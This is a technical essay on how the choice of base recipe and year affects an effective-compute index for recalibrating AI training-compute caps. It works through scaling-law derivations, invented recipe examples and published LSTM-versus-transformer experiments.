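# Choosing the reference architecture and base year for an effective-compute index of AI training

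## Effective compute and why it needs a base

Effective compute measures AI progress by how much computation an older, fixed training method would need to match a given model. Researchers use it to put bigger training runs and better training methods on one scale. Several proposals for slowing AI development include a training cap, which is a legal or agreed limit on the computation used to train one model. Such a cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, unless it is repeatedly lowered. Effective compute offers a rule for how much to lower it, but only after someone has chosen the older method to use as the base.

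### Training compute and loss

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In their example, one NVIDIA A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore need about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

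A developer can also work out the total from the design of the model, before the run starts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced an approximation that most of the field still uses. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs roughly 6ND operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP.

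Loss is the model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty in the right token gives zero. Log-perplexity is another name for the average of these losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers' models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI has published log-perplexity for 13 of its models on a single held-out dataset drawn from its own code. The same models would have different losses on a different text,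 so a loss figure means little without its dataset.

### The scaling curve and the recipe

More compute lowers the loss, with steadily diminishing returns. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the pattern with three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even a perfect model cannot know which word a writer will pick next. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows. For any compute budget C there is a best way to split 6ND = C between the two, and putting that best split back into the formula leaves a curve in compute alone. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same form:

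L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

This is the scaling curve. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part above it is the reducible loss, and the exponent b sets how fast the reducible loss falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for small models of a modern type. With b at 0.1, ten times the compute removes only about 21 percent of the reducible loss.

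The constants in the curve are specific to a recipe, which is everything that turns compute into a trained model: the architecture (how the parameters connect), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting them), the split between model size and data, the corpus of training text, and the tokeniser that cuts the text into tokens. Changing any of these may shift or tilt the curve.

Sources differ on what a recipe includes. Gundlach and colleagues count architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and the split between model size and data, but ran no experiments on the choice of corpus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a wider definition for the methods it would control. That definition includes data curation and data generation,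 but excludes techniques such as prompting that do not change a model's parameters.

An effective-compute base that specifies an architecture but not a training corpus leaves out a large source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer corpora cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The study used only small models and one set of fairly easy benchmarks, so the ratio between these factors may well differ at the frontier.

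### Why a cap in FLOP loosens

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They chose that cap based on mid-2025 methods. It is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time. They expect models trained at the cap to become more capable, potentially much more, before such a treaty could take effect.

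The reason is that a better recipe moves the scaling curve down, so the same compute reaches a lower loss. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the performance effect, in which a fixed budget yields more performance each year. A developer could train at exactly 10^24 FLOP every year and produce a stronger model each time without ever breaking the rule. The paper also describes an access effect, in which a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. For a cap, the access effect is mostly an enforcement problem. As *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

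Recalibration means changing the cap to offset better methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that new architectures and training techniques will soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and recommends giving regulators the power to revise it quickly. How far they should lower it depends on how fast methods improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. At 3× a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. At 60×, it would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^22 after one year, close to the level where Scher and colleagues only begin to require monitoring.

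Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a compute threshold might need to come down. One reason to lower it more slowly is that society may get better at coping with models of a given capability, so the same model would pose less risk. Another is that a low threshold also catches startups and academics. But a regulator who wants to offset only half the efficiency gain still has to know how large the gain is.

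### Effective compute and the efficiency multiplier

Suppose a developer trains a model with a new recipe and 10^24 FLOP. An older recipe, which serves as the base, would need 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same performance. The model's effective compute is then 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its efficiency multiplier is 4, the ratio of effective compute to the compute actually used.

The literature often calls the multiplier a compute-equivalent gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain more generally as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old recipe with C FLOP. In the example, C is 4 × 10^24 and f(C) is 4.

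With loss as the performance measure, the calculation amounts to reading the base's scaling curve backwards. Take the new model's loss, find the point where the base's curve reaches that loss, and read off the compute:

effective compute = (a / (loss − L₀))^(1/b)

Here is the example again with an invented base curve, where L₀ is 1.9 and b is 0.1. Suppose the base reaches a loss of 2.50 at 10^24 FLOP and the new recipe reaches 2.42 with the same compute. To match the new recipe, the base must cut its reducible loss from 0.60 to 0.52, which takes about four times the compute. The curve is so flat that this fourfold difference in compute changes the loss by only 0.08, and an error of 0.01 in the measured loss would change the effective compute by about a fifth.

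A regulator could use this to recalibrate the cap. If the cap is meant to rule out anything better than what the base achieves at 10^24 FLOP, developers with the new recipe should get a cap of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This assumes that the multiplier is still 4 at the smaller scale, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates two cases. In one, better software shifts the whole curve sideways by the same factor. In the other, the curve also gets steeper, which produces a scale-dependent gain that grows with the size of the run.

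### A relative number

Heim and Koessler describe effective compute as "a relative metric". It is relative because the formula uses a, b and L₀, which all come from the base. The same 10^24 FLOP run therefore has a different multiplier when measured against different bases. The multiplier is 1 by definition against the run's own recipe and 4 against the base in the example, and it would be 100 against an even older recipe that needed 10^26 FLOP to match the run.

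If a new model's loss is below the base's irreducible loss, no amount of compute lets the base match it, so the new model's effective compute is undefined. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a milder form of this problem in image recognition, where one well-known estimate is based on how much less compute newer systems needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. An easier target than AlexNet would make the measured progress smaller, because early systems could have reached it with a bit more compute. A harder target would make better algorithms appear to explain nearly all the progress, because an early system might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

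Anyone reporting effective compute also needs to state the performance measure. Heim and Koessler give the example "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", where the measure is test loss and the implied base is the recipe behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Test loss changes smoothly with compute but is an indirect measure of what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks are closer to real abilities, but scores on them can jump, and developers can game them. Patel and Han had to use benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different corpora, and they expect that tests of coding or problem solving would have produced very different multipliers. The timing of the measurement also matters because fine-tuning after the main run can raise performance a good deal with little extra compute.

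Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should not use effective compute for now, because there is no standard method for measuring it, outsiders lack access to the models, and nobody can measure it before a model exists. These are strong reasons against a law that limits each model's effective compute directly. They are weaker reasons against recalibration, where the law still sets its threshold in plain FLOP and the index serves only to revise that threshold from time to time. Recalibration requires good measurements of only a few representative training recipes.

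### Candidate bases

The oldest plausible base is a recurrent network from before 2017, most likely an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. This base would cover nearly the whole modern history of language modelling, but hardly anyone trains large LSTMs. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs of Gundlach and colleagues stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so estimating the LSTM equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run requires extrapolating across at least seven orders of magnitude. "An LSTM" is also too vague to be a recipe. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, had to choose between one layer and two, and chose one because it did better at both ends of their size range.

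The next candidate is a transformer of the 2017 design. It processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw directly on the ones before it. Nearly all large language models descend from this design, so it is a natural starting point for an index. But the base must also specify how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with growing compute budgets to put most of the increase into bigger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. The same 2017 architecture therefore has two scaling curves, depending on which division the base uses.

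A frontier recipe from 2023 is a third option. It would come from runs at least as large as a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so it would need much less extrapolation, but leading developers keep their recipes secret. Whoever specifies this base would also have to say whether it is a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so it can hold more parameters for the same compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, put the gain over an ordinary "dense" transformer at about 2×, so this choice could halve or double a cap.

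The last candidate is a base replaced on a schedule, much as statistical agencies update the base periods of their price indices. Replacing the base, or rebasing, keeps it close to current practice, so measuring against it stays feasible. But each replacement requires a link factor, a number that converts values on the old base into values on the new one.

Suppose negotiators agree to cap training at 10^24 FLOP this year, and to recalibrate the cap every year so that the effective compute it allows stays constant. Would next year's cap depend on whether the base is an LSTM or a 2023 recipe? And if they replaced the base after five years, would the replacement itself change the cap?

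## When the choice of base changes the cap: the derivation

If negotiators fix the cap as a level of loss and convert that loss into effective compute with the base's full scaling curve, developers are allowed the same number of FLOP whether the base is an LSTM or a 2023 recipe. Replacing the base later doesn't change that number either. If regulators convert with a single multiplier instead, as they may be tempted to, the cap depends on the base and can differ by a factor of hundreds in the worst case.

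### Deriving effective compute

Assume for now that every recipe has the same irreducible loss L₀, so that only the reducible loss matters. A recipe X trained with C FLOP has a reducible loss of

R_X(C) = a_X · C^(−α_X)

This is the scaling curve without L₀, with α for the exponent. A larger α means a steeper curve.

The effective compute of this run under a base B is the compute E at which B has the same reducible loss:

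a_B · E^(−α_B) = a_X · C^(−α_X)

Solving for E gives

E = (a_B / a_X)^(1/α_B) · C^(α_X/α_B)

If the exponent ratio α_X/α_B equals 1, E is a fixed multiple of C, and the efficiency multiplier is the same for small and large runs. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports such a case in its comparison of a new architecture, NESTOR, with a mixture-of-experts transformer. The two fitted exponents agree to three digits, and NESTOR's measured advantage of 1.13× to 1.29× shows no trend across the four scales tested.

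If the exponent ratio α_X/α_B is above 1, the multiplier grows with compute, in proportion to C^(α_X/α_B − 1). *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna et al., 2026) reports this for a transformer that becomes deeper partway through training. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the paper's fitted curves project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. These two figures imply an exponent ratio of about 1.05, so a small difference in exponents can change the multiplier considerably over five orders of magnitude of compute.

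The same idea works without power laws. In reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns by trial and error, scores may not follow a regular trend as compute increases. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) therefore uses compute itself as the performance scale. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the minimum compute that a chosen family of models needs to match that agent's score.

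### Why the base drops out

Suppose an agreement bars developers from training any model with a reducible loss below ℓ. To express this limit in effective compute, regulators find K_B, the compute at which the base B reaches ℓ. A run is legal if its effective compute is at most K_B.

More compute always lowers B's loss. A run's effective compute is therefore within K_B exactly when B's loss at that effective compute is ℓ or higher. But B's loss at that effective compute is, by definition, the run's own loss. So a run that uses recipe X and C FLOP is legal exactly when

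R_X(C) ≥ ℓ

B does not appear in this condition, so a developer with recipe X may train until X itself reaches ℓ, whichever base the regulators picked. The proof assumes only that the curves keep falling as compute rises, so they don't have to be power laws.

Rebasing works the same way. To move the cap from B to a new base B′, regulators find the compute at which B′ matches the loss of B at K_B. With power laws, this is

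K_B′ = (a_B′ / a_B)^(1/α_B′) · K_B^(α_B/α_B′)

The new number may be far larger or smaller than the old one, but it allows the same runs. The formula raises K_B to a power, so a single link factor converts every value correctly only if the two exponents are equal. Re-referencing a price index, by contrast, rescales the whole series by one factor.

### Three invented recipes

Suppose an old recipe O has an exponent of 0.08, a newer recipe T has an exponent of 0.10, and the two reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP. The gap is somewhat narrower than the one Gundlach and colleagues measured between an LSTM and a modern transformer. The exponent ratio is 1.25, so matching a T run takes O

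E = 10^15 · (C / 10^15)^1.25

The table shows the effect at several scales. The second column gives T's reducible loss as a share of its value at 10^15 FLOP.

| Compute used by T (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute O needs to match it (FLOP) | Multiplier in O-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 100% | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 63% | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 |
| 10^21 | 25% | 3.2 × 10^22 | 32 |
| 10^25 | 10% | 3.2 × 10^27 | 316 |
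| 10^26 | 7.9% | 5.6 × 10^28 | 562 |

Negotiators agree that developers using T may train with up to 10^25 FLOP. They write this cap as 10^25 if the base is T and as 3.2 × 10^27 if the base is O.

Then someone invents recipe N, which is four times as efficient as T at every scale. N needs 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match T at 10^25, so that is the right cap for developers who use N. A run of N at that size has an effective compute of 10^25 in T-units and 3.2 × 10^27 in O-units, which is exactly the limit in each case. Both bases therefore allow the developer to use the same number of chips for the same time, although N's multiplier is 4 under T and 1,265 under O.

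### What the result needs

The base cancels out only if everyone uses the same performance measure, the curves are accurate, and the base can reach the target loss.

The size of an efficiency gain can depend heavily on how it is measured. In Chen and colleagues' results, the growing transformer had a 1.8× advantage by loss at about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. On their fitted curves for CORE, a set of language benchmarks, the standard transformer needed 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing one to match the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The spread can be far wider for changes made after the main training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which fine-tunes a model to follow instructions, improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training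 compute would. It gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. An agency that replaces its base and its test in the same year could therefore shift the cap a long way, even with a perfect conversion between bases.

Accurate curves take careful tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately, because reusing the standard transformer's settings for one of their variants erased its improvement in the exponent. Old bases are especially likely to be poorly tuned, since few people still work on them. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve their LSTM's results.

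Even a well-tuned curve leaves some error. Chen and colleagues checked theirs by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. That error is small, but on the invented base curve from the previous section, a drop in loss from 2.42 to 2.39 multiplies effective compute by about 1.8.

Only a failure of the last condition can break the result completely. Suppose O levels off at 12 percent of the reducible loss it had at 10^15 FLOP. T gets below that level at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and every larger T run has infinite effective compute in O-units. The agreed cap of 10^25 FLOP for T then has no equivalent in O-units, so the choice of base changes the cap, and careful conversion can't fix this. Any finite cap in O-units would stop T before 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while an infinite one would allow every run.

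It isn't clear how often this would happen with real recipes. Gundlach and colleagues treat irreducible loss as a property of the text, not of the model. When they fitted it separately for an LSTM, an early transformer and a modern one, it came out close to 1.9 each time. That supports using the same irreducible loss across architectures, but their models had fewer than 30 million parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, and defines its efficiency measure only where the dense model can reach the same loss. However, its power law has no irreducible term, which implies that the dense model can reach any loss with enough compute. A regulator who used a curve of that form could not tell from it when the base was unable to reach a given loss.

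A base may also reach the target in theory but not in practice. In the example, O would need 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about a thousand times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Anyone is unlikely to use that much compute on an obsolete recipe just to check the conversion.

### Shortcuts that let the base back in

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but warns that the concept reduces progress to a single dimension. Effective compute therefore doesn't show whether a method helps more at small or large scale. The shortcuts below all fail because they treat a multiplier that changes with scale as if it were constant.

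One simple way to recalibrate is to divide the cap by the growth in the largest runs' multiplier. This works with T as the base: the multiplier of a 10^25 FLOP run rises from 1 with recipe T to 4 with recipe N, so the new cap is 2.5 × 10^24. With O as the base, the multiplier rises from 316 to 1,789, a factor of 5.66, and the new cap would be 1.8 × 10^24, about 30 percent too low. The growth is too large because a 10^25 run of N reaches a loss well below the agreed one, where O is even further behind. At the correct cap of 2.5 × 10^24, N's multiplier in O-units is 1,265, which is four times 316.

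The multiplier can grow even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose developers keep using T, but their largest runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP while the treaty is still under negotiation. The multiplier rises from 316 to 562 in O-units but stays at 1 in T-units. A regulator using O-units who mistook the rise for better methods would needlessly cut the cap to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The same would happen below the cap if runs grew from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

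Gundlach and colleagues describe a more realistic version, with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The multiplier of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a dense transformer. The second result assumes that the 2× mixture-of-experts advantage is constant, which may well be wrong. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found that the advantage grows with the compute budget, to more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for one design. If so, the multiplier would also grow somewhat against a dense base, but the general point about old bases would still hold.

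Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this point to training caps. In their proposed treaty, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that measured progress came from growing training runs, it should slow once a cap stops the growth. A fixed cap would then remain more effective than they expect, and cutting it by a factor of three every year would be too much. This reasoning seems right for pretraining loss. Forethought admits that the evidence is much thinner for reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which now account for a lot of progress.

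The crudest rebasing error is to change the base without changing the number. If a law caps effective compute at 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP with O as the base, and regulators replace O with T but keep the figure, T developers may then use 3.2 × 10^27 actual FLOP, 316 times the original limit. The opposite switch tightens the cap, but by a different factor. A cap of 10^25 FLOP in T-units, reread in O-units, would limit T developers to 10^23 actual FLOP, which is 100 times too strict.

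Even a competent agency might well use a link factor from the wrong scale by mistake. Large training runs are expensive, so an agency would probably compare the two bases using smaller runs. If it compared them at the point where T uses 10^21 FLOP, it would get a link factor of 32. Dividing 3.2 × 10^27 by 32 gives a cap of 10^26 in T-units, which is ten times too high. Each additional factor of 10,000 between the test and the cap would multiply the error by another ten.

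A safety margin wouldn't necessarily help, because some gains shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 carefully tuned optimisers. The best alternatives to AdamW, a widely used optimiser, were only modestly faster, and their speedup fell to 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion parameters. In a study Forethought cites, filtering the training data helped at small scale but stopped helping with enough compute. Small experiments would exaggerate the link factor for changes like these, making the new cap too strict.

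The choice of base also affects rules about relative increases. Suppose developers must repeat their safety tests whenever effective compute has grown by a factor of four. A fourfold increase in O-units is a 4^0.8-fold, or 3.0-fold, increase in T-units. Under the same wording, a developer who keeps using T would have to repeat the tests after increasing its actual compute 3.0-fold if the base is O, and fourfold if the base is T.

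Finally, the estimate of an old base's curve may change after the law is in force. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated their results with the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 percent smaller and 25 percent larger than they measured. They kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, within the range of their experiments. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×, compared with 3,360× originally.

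The same test on the invented recipes changes T's exponent to 0.095 or 0.105, and the exponent ratio from 1.25 to 1.19 or 1.31. If the law sets the cap at 3.2 × 10^27 O-units, the physical cap for T moves from 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 or 3.3 × 10^24, a tenfold range with no change in the law or in how anyone trains models. A cap of 10^25 T-units would stay where it was. So would a cap fixed as a loss, because regulators would update its value in O-units along with the curve.

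Most of these errors disappear when the base has the same exponent as current recipes. A link factor of 4 converts correctly between T and N at every scale, and a fourfold increase means the same thing in either unit. Keeping the old number after rebasing would still wrongly loosen the cap, but by a factor of 4 instead of 316. This is a good argument for a recent base if regulators are going to use shortcuts.

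### Where to measure the gain

A recent base doesn't remove the problem if the next recipe has a steeper curve. Suppose recipe S has an exponent of 0.11 and reaches the same loss as T at 10^19 FLOP. Researchers who compare the two at that scale will find no gain, and at 10^17 FLOP S looks worse than T, with a multiplier of 0.63. A regulator relying on either test would leave the cap at 10^25 FLOP, but T would need 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP to match the loss S reaches at that cap.

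Measuring at the scale of the cap avoids this mistake, but there are two ways to do it:

- **Equal compute:** Train S with 10^25 FLOP and ask how much T would need to match it. The answer is 4.0 × 10^25, so the gain is 4.0×.
- **Equal performance:** Train T with 10^25 FLOP and ask how much S would need to match it. The answer is 2.8 × 10^24, so the gain is 3.5×.

Both figures are correct efficiency multipliers, but they describe different runs of S. On a graph of loss against compute, each is the horizontal distance between the curves for S and T. The equal-compute figure is the distance at the loss S reaches with 10^25 FLOP, and the equal-performance figure is the distance at the higher loss T reaches with the same compute. If the curves are parallel, as they are for T and N, the distance is the same at every loss, so the two methods agree.

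The literature uses both equal-compute and equal-performance measures. Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain at equal compute. They take a model trained with compute C, add the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that would have produced the same performance without it. The gain is C′/C. Gundlach and colleagues index their gain by the compute of the old recipe, which makes it an equal-performance measure at that budget. Chen and colleagues do the same, so their projected 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP is an equal-performance figure, while their curves imply about 2.8× at equal compute.

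Recalibration needs the equal-performance figure, because the agreement fixed the loss that T reaches with 10^25 FLOP and regulators want to know how much compute a developer now needs to reach it. With S, that is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^25 divided by 3.5. Dividing by 4.0 would give 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is stricter than the limit the parties agreed because S would then only match a T run of 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

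An error of this size hardly matters compared with the uncertainty in the curves, but it becomes serious when the exponents are further apart. If the original agreement had allowed 10^25 FLOP with recipe O, the right cap for T would be 10^23 FLOP, because the gain at equal performance is 100×. Dividing instead by the equal-compute gain at 10^25 FLOP, which is 316×, would give a cap of 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third of the correct value.

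Recalibration therefore depends on the access effect, called "catch-up" progress in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis of published models. Only catch-up at the performance level of the cap matters, and a rapid fall in the compute needed to train much weaker models may be weak evidence of it. Catch-up can also be fast because developers train small models on the output of larger ones, and a cap would restrict the supply of new, larger models.

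Equal performance is also easier to measure under a cap. Regulators can record T's loss at 10^25 FLOP once, then test S with increasing amounts of compute until it reaches the same loss. None of these runs exceeds the cap. Measuring the equal-compute gain directly would require training T with 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the cap.

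## Training experiments that compare old and new recipes

The last section used invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, but real exponents can differ by more. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and found a gap wide enough that the choice of base could determine whether a regulator cuts a cap every year or only once.

### An LSTM against two transformers

The researchers trained three families of small language models from scratch on C4, a public corpus of web text:

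- **The modern transformer** has the components most developers now use.
- **The retro transformer** is the same model with four components swapped back to roughly their 2017 form: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word order, and the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).
- **The LSTM** has one layer and takes most of its settings from a well-tuned model of 2017.

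All three used the same tokeniser and the AdamW optimiser. For each family, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, then used the results to set the rate in the main runs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the researchers fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

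| Recipe | Exponent | Reducible loss at C FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) |

The LSTM isn't far behind the modern transformer at small scale, but the gap widens quickly because the exponent ratio is 1.39. Reaching a loss of 5.3 takes the transformer about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM 7.9 times as much. At a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needs about 25 times as much compute as the transformer, according to the fitted curves.

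The two transformers have much closer scaling exponents, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern one's advantage as independent of scale. That is reasonable within the range of their experiments but less safe at the scale where a cap would apply. If exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 held from 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP, the modern transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of 2.5.

They also changed components one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Multiplying the separate gains gives the modern transformer a predicted advantage of 3.55× over the retro one and 21.7× over the LSTM, but the measured advantages are 1.33× and 7.9×. They suggest that swapping one old part into a new system exaggerates how much that part has improved, just as a Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. An agency building an index therefore has to train the whole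 old recipe and the whole new one, rather than multiply published gains for separate components.

Even then, the estimate depends on how the agency analyzes its data. The 1.33× comes from the fitted curves, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute they use for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM at that scale. The switch from the LSTM to a transformer accounts for 352×, a better split between model size and data for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×, most of which is the 2× they assume for mixture-of-experts models. Ho and colleagues had put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×.

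The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The statistical error in the exponents is tiny, at most 0.001, and changing the irreducible loss makes little difference. Training the LSTM differently could matter far more, because the total is so sensitive to the gap between the exponents. In the first version of the paper, a year earlier, the total was 6,930×. The revision halved that estimate, and any cap written in LSTM units would have changed with it. Nobody seems to have replicated the LSTM runs, although the final experiments took only three days on eight V100s, an old NVIDIA chip.

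The original transformers of 2017 offer a rough check on the extrapolation at an intermediate scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they needed 20 to 50 times less compute than the best rival translation systems. The smaller of these transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and at that budget the fitted curves give the retro transformer an advantage of about 90× over the LSTM. The extrapolation may therefore be somewhat high, although the two figures needn't agree closely, because translation is a different task and the rivals weren't plain LSTMs.

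The 3,360× total may also be the wrong kind of gain for a regulator to use. Gundlach and colleagues define their gain by the old recipe's compute, but this total looks like an equal-compute figure. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute to match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to 352 × 3.7. But a retro transformer needs about 1/230 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Recalibrating an LSTM-era cap requires the second kind of number, so dividing the cap by the published total would make it several times too low.

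### The same transformer with a different split

The 3.7× in that total comes from switching from the division of compute between model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 to the one that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. It involves no new architecture. The later recommendation is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with it.

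Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training anything. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula as the truth and asked what loss a developer would get by following the older advice, which sets

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

They then asked how much compute the best split would need for the same loss. Dividing the first budget by the second gives the multiplier:

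M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The first fraction is the loss from having too small a model, and the second is the loss from having too little data. Under the older advice, the data grows slowly, so the second fraction is the larger one in large runs.

| Compute under the older advice (FLOP) | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
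| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^25 | 46× |

As compute grows, the gain from the newer split between parameters and tokens first shrinks to nothing and then grows without limit. An agency that compared the two splits at 10^19 FLOP would conclude that they were equally good. At 10^25 FLOP, following the older advice would mean training a model with 6.4 trillion parameters on only 260 billion tokens. At the now common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens.

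If a treaty capped training at 10^25 FLOP with the older split as its base, developers who used the better split should be allowed only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Both recipes could fairly be called a "2017 transformer". The loss formula may not hold so far outside the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, especially for such a lopsided model, but the direction of the error is clear.

### One series of models, two growth rates

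As the last section mentioned, when Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts transformers get larger, their multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year against an LSTM but stays at 2× against a dense transformer. All of that growth comes from bigger training runs. The paper uses Epoch AI's estimate that the compute of frontier models grows 4.2-fold a year. With an exponent ratio of 1.39, making a run 4.2 times bigger raises its multiplier against the LSTM by a factor of 4.2^0.39, or roughly 1.7, which is slightly more than the paper's factor of about 1.63.

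Suppose negotiators set a cap of 10^25 FLOP while developers use dense transformers, and developers then switch to mixture-of-experts models. One regulator cuts the cap by the LSTM growth rate every year, while another cuts it to offset the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers.

| Year | Cap with an LSTM base (FLOP) | Cap with a dense transformer base (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
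| 1 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 8.7 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

The second regulator halves the cap once and then leaves it alone. After five years, its cap is almost six times the first regulator's, because the first regulator's schedule is based on training runs continuing to grow, but the cap has stopped that growth. A regulator who remeasured the multiplier at the cap each year would notice the mistake.

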